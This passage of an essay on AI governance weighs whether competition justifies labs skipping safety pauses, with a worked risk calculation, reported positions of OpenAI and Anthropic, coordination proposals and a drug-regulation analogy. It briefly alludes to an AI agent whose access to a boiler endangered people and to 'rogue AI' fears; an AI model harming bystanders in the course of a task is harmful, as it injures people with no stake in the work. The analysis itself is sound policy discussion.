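A company that stops to review its experiments may fall behind one that doesn't. In August, when OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic maintained that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to go public. Competition can also influence the safety rules themselves. In 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it rated as a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

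The argument against pausing is stronger when the rival is more dangerous. Suppose a careful company has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if it carries on and 1% if it pauses to add safeguards, while its rival has a 3% chance. Suppose also that only the company in the lead can cause the disaster. Pausing then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of losing the lead to the rival is below 50%.

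Risk if the careful company pauses: (1 − q) × 1% + q × 3%

This is below 2% as long as q is less than one half. So even on assumptions that favour the objection, a pause reduces the total risk unless it is more likely than not to lose the lead. A two-week pause would rarely lose the lead, though a year-long one might. The companies doing the calculation also have a motive to overestimate both q and how reckless their rivals are.

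The objection hardly applies to most of a protocol. A company would lose very little of its lead by removing an agent's access to a boiler, keeping separate harm records and reporting injuries within a week. And being in a race does not entitle a company to endanger a stranger who has nothing to gain from who wins.

Long pauses probably do need an agreement. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although Siddiqui thought consensus might be hard to reach (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development across the industry. OpenAI has since proposed thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold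 would lie or how a developer would pass it (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to change companies' incentives and support independent assessment. Drug regulation works this way. A drug company that spends three years on a trial does not lose the market to a competitor that skipped the trial, because the regulator bars the competitor from selling its drug. Until AI developers face a comparable rule, each company's willingness to fall behind its competitors will limit how strong its review process is.
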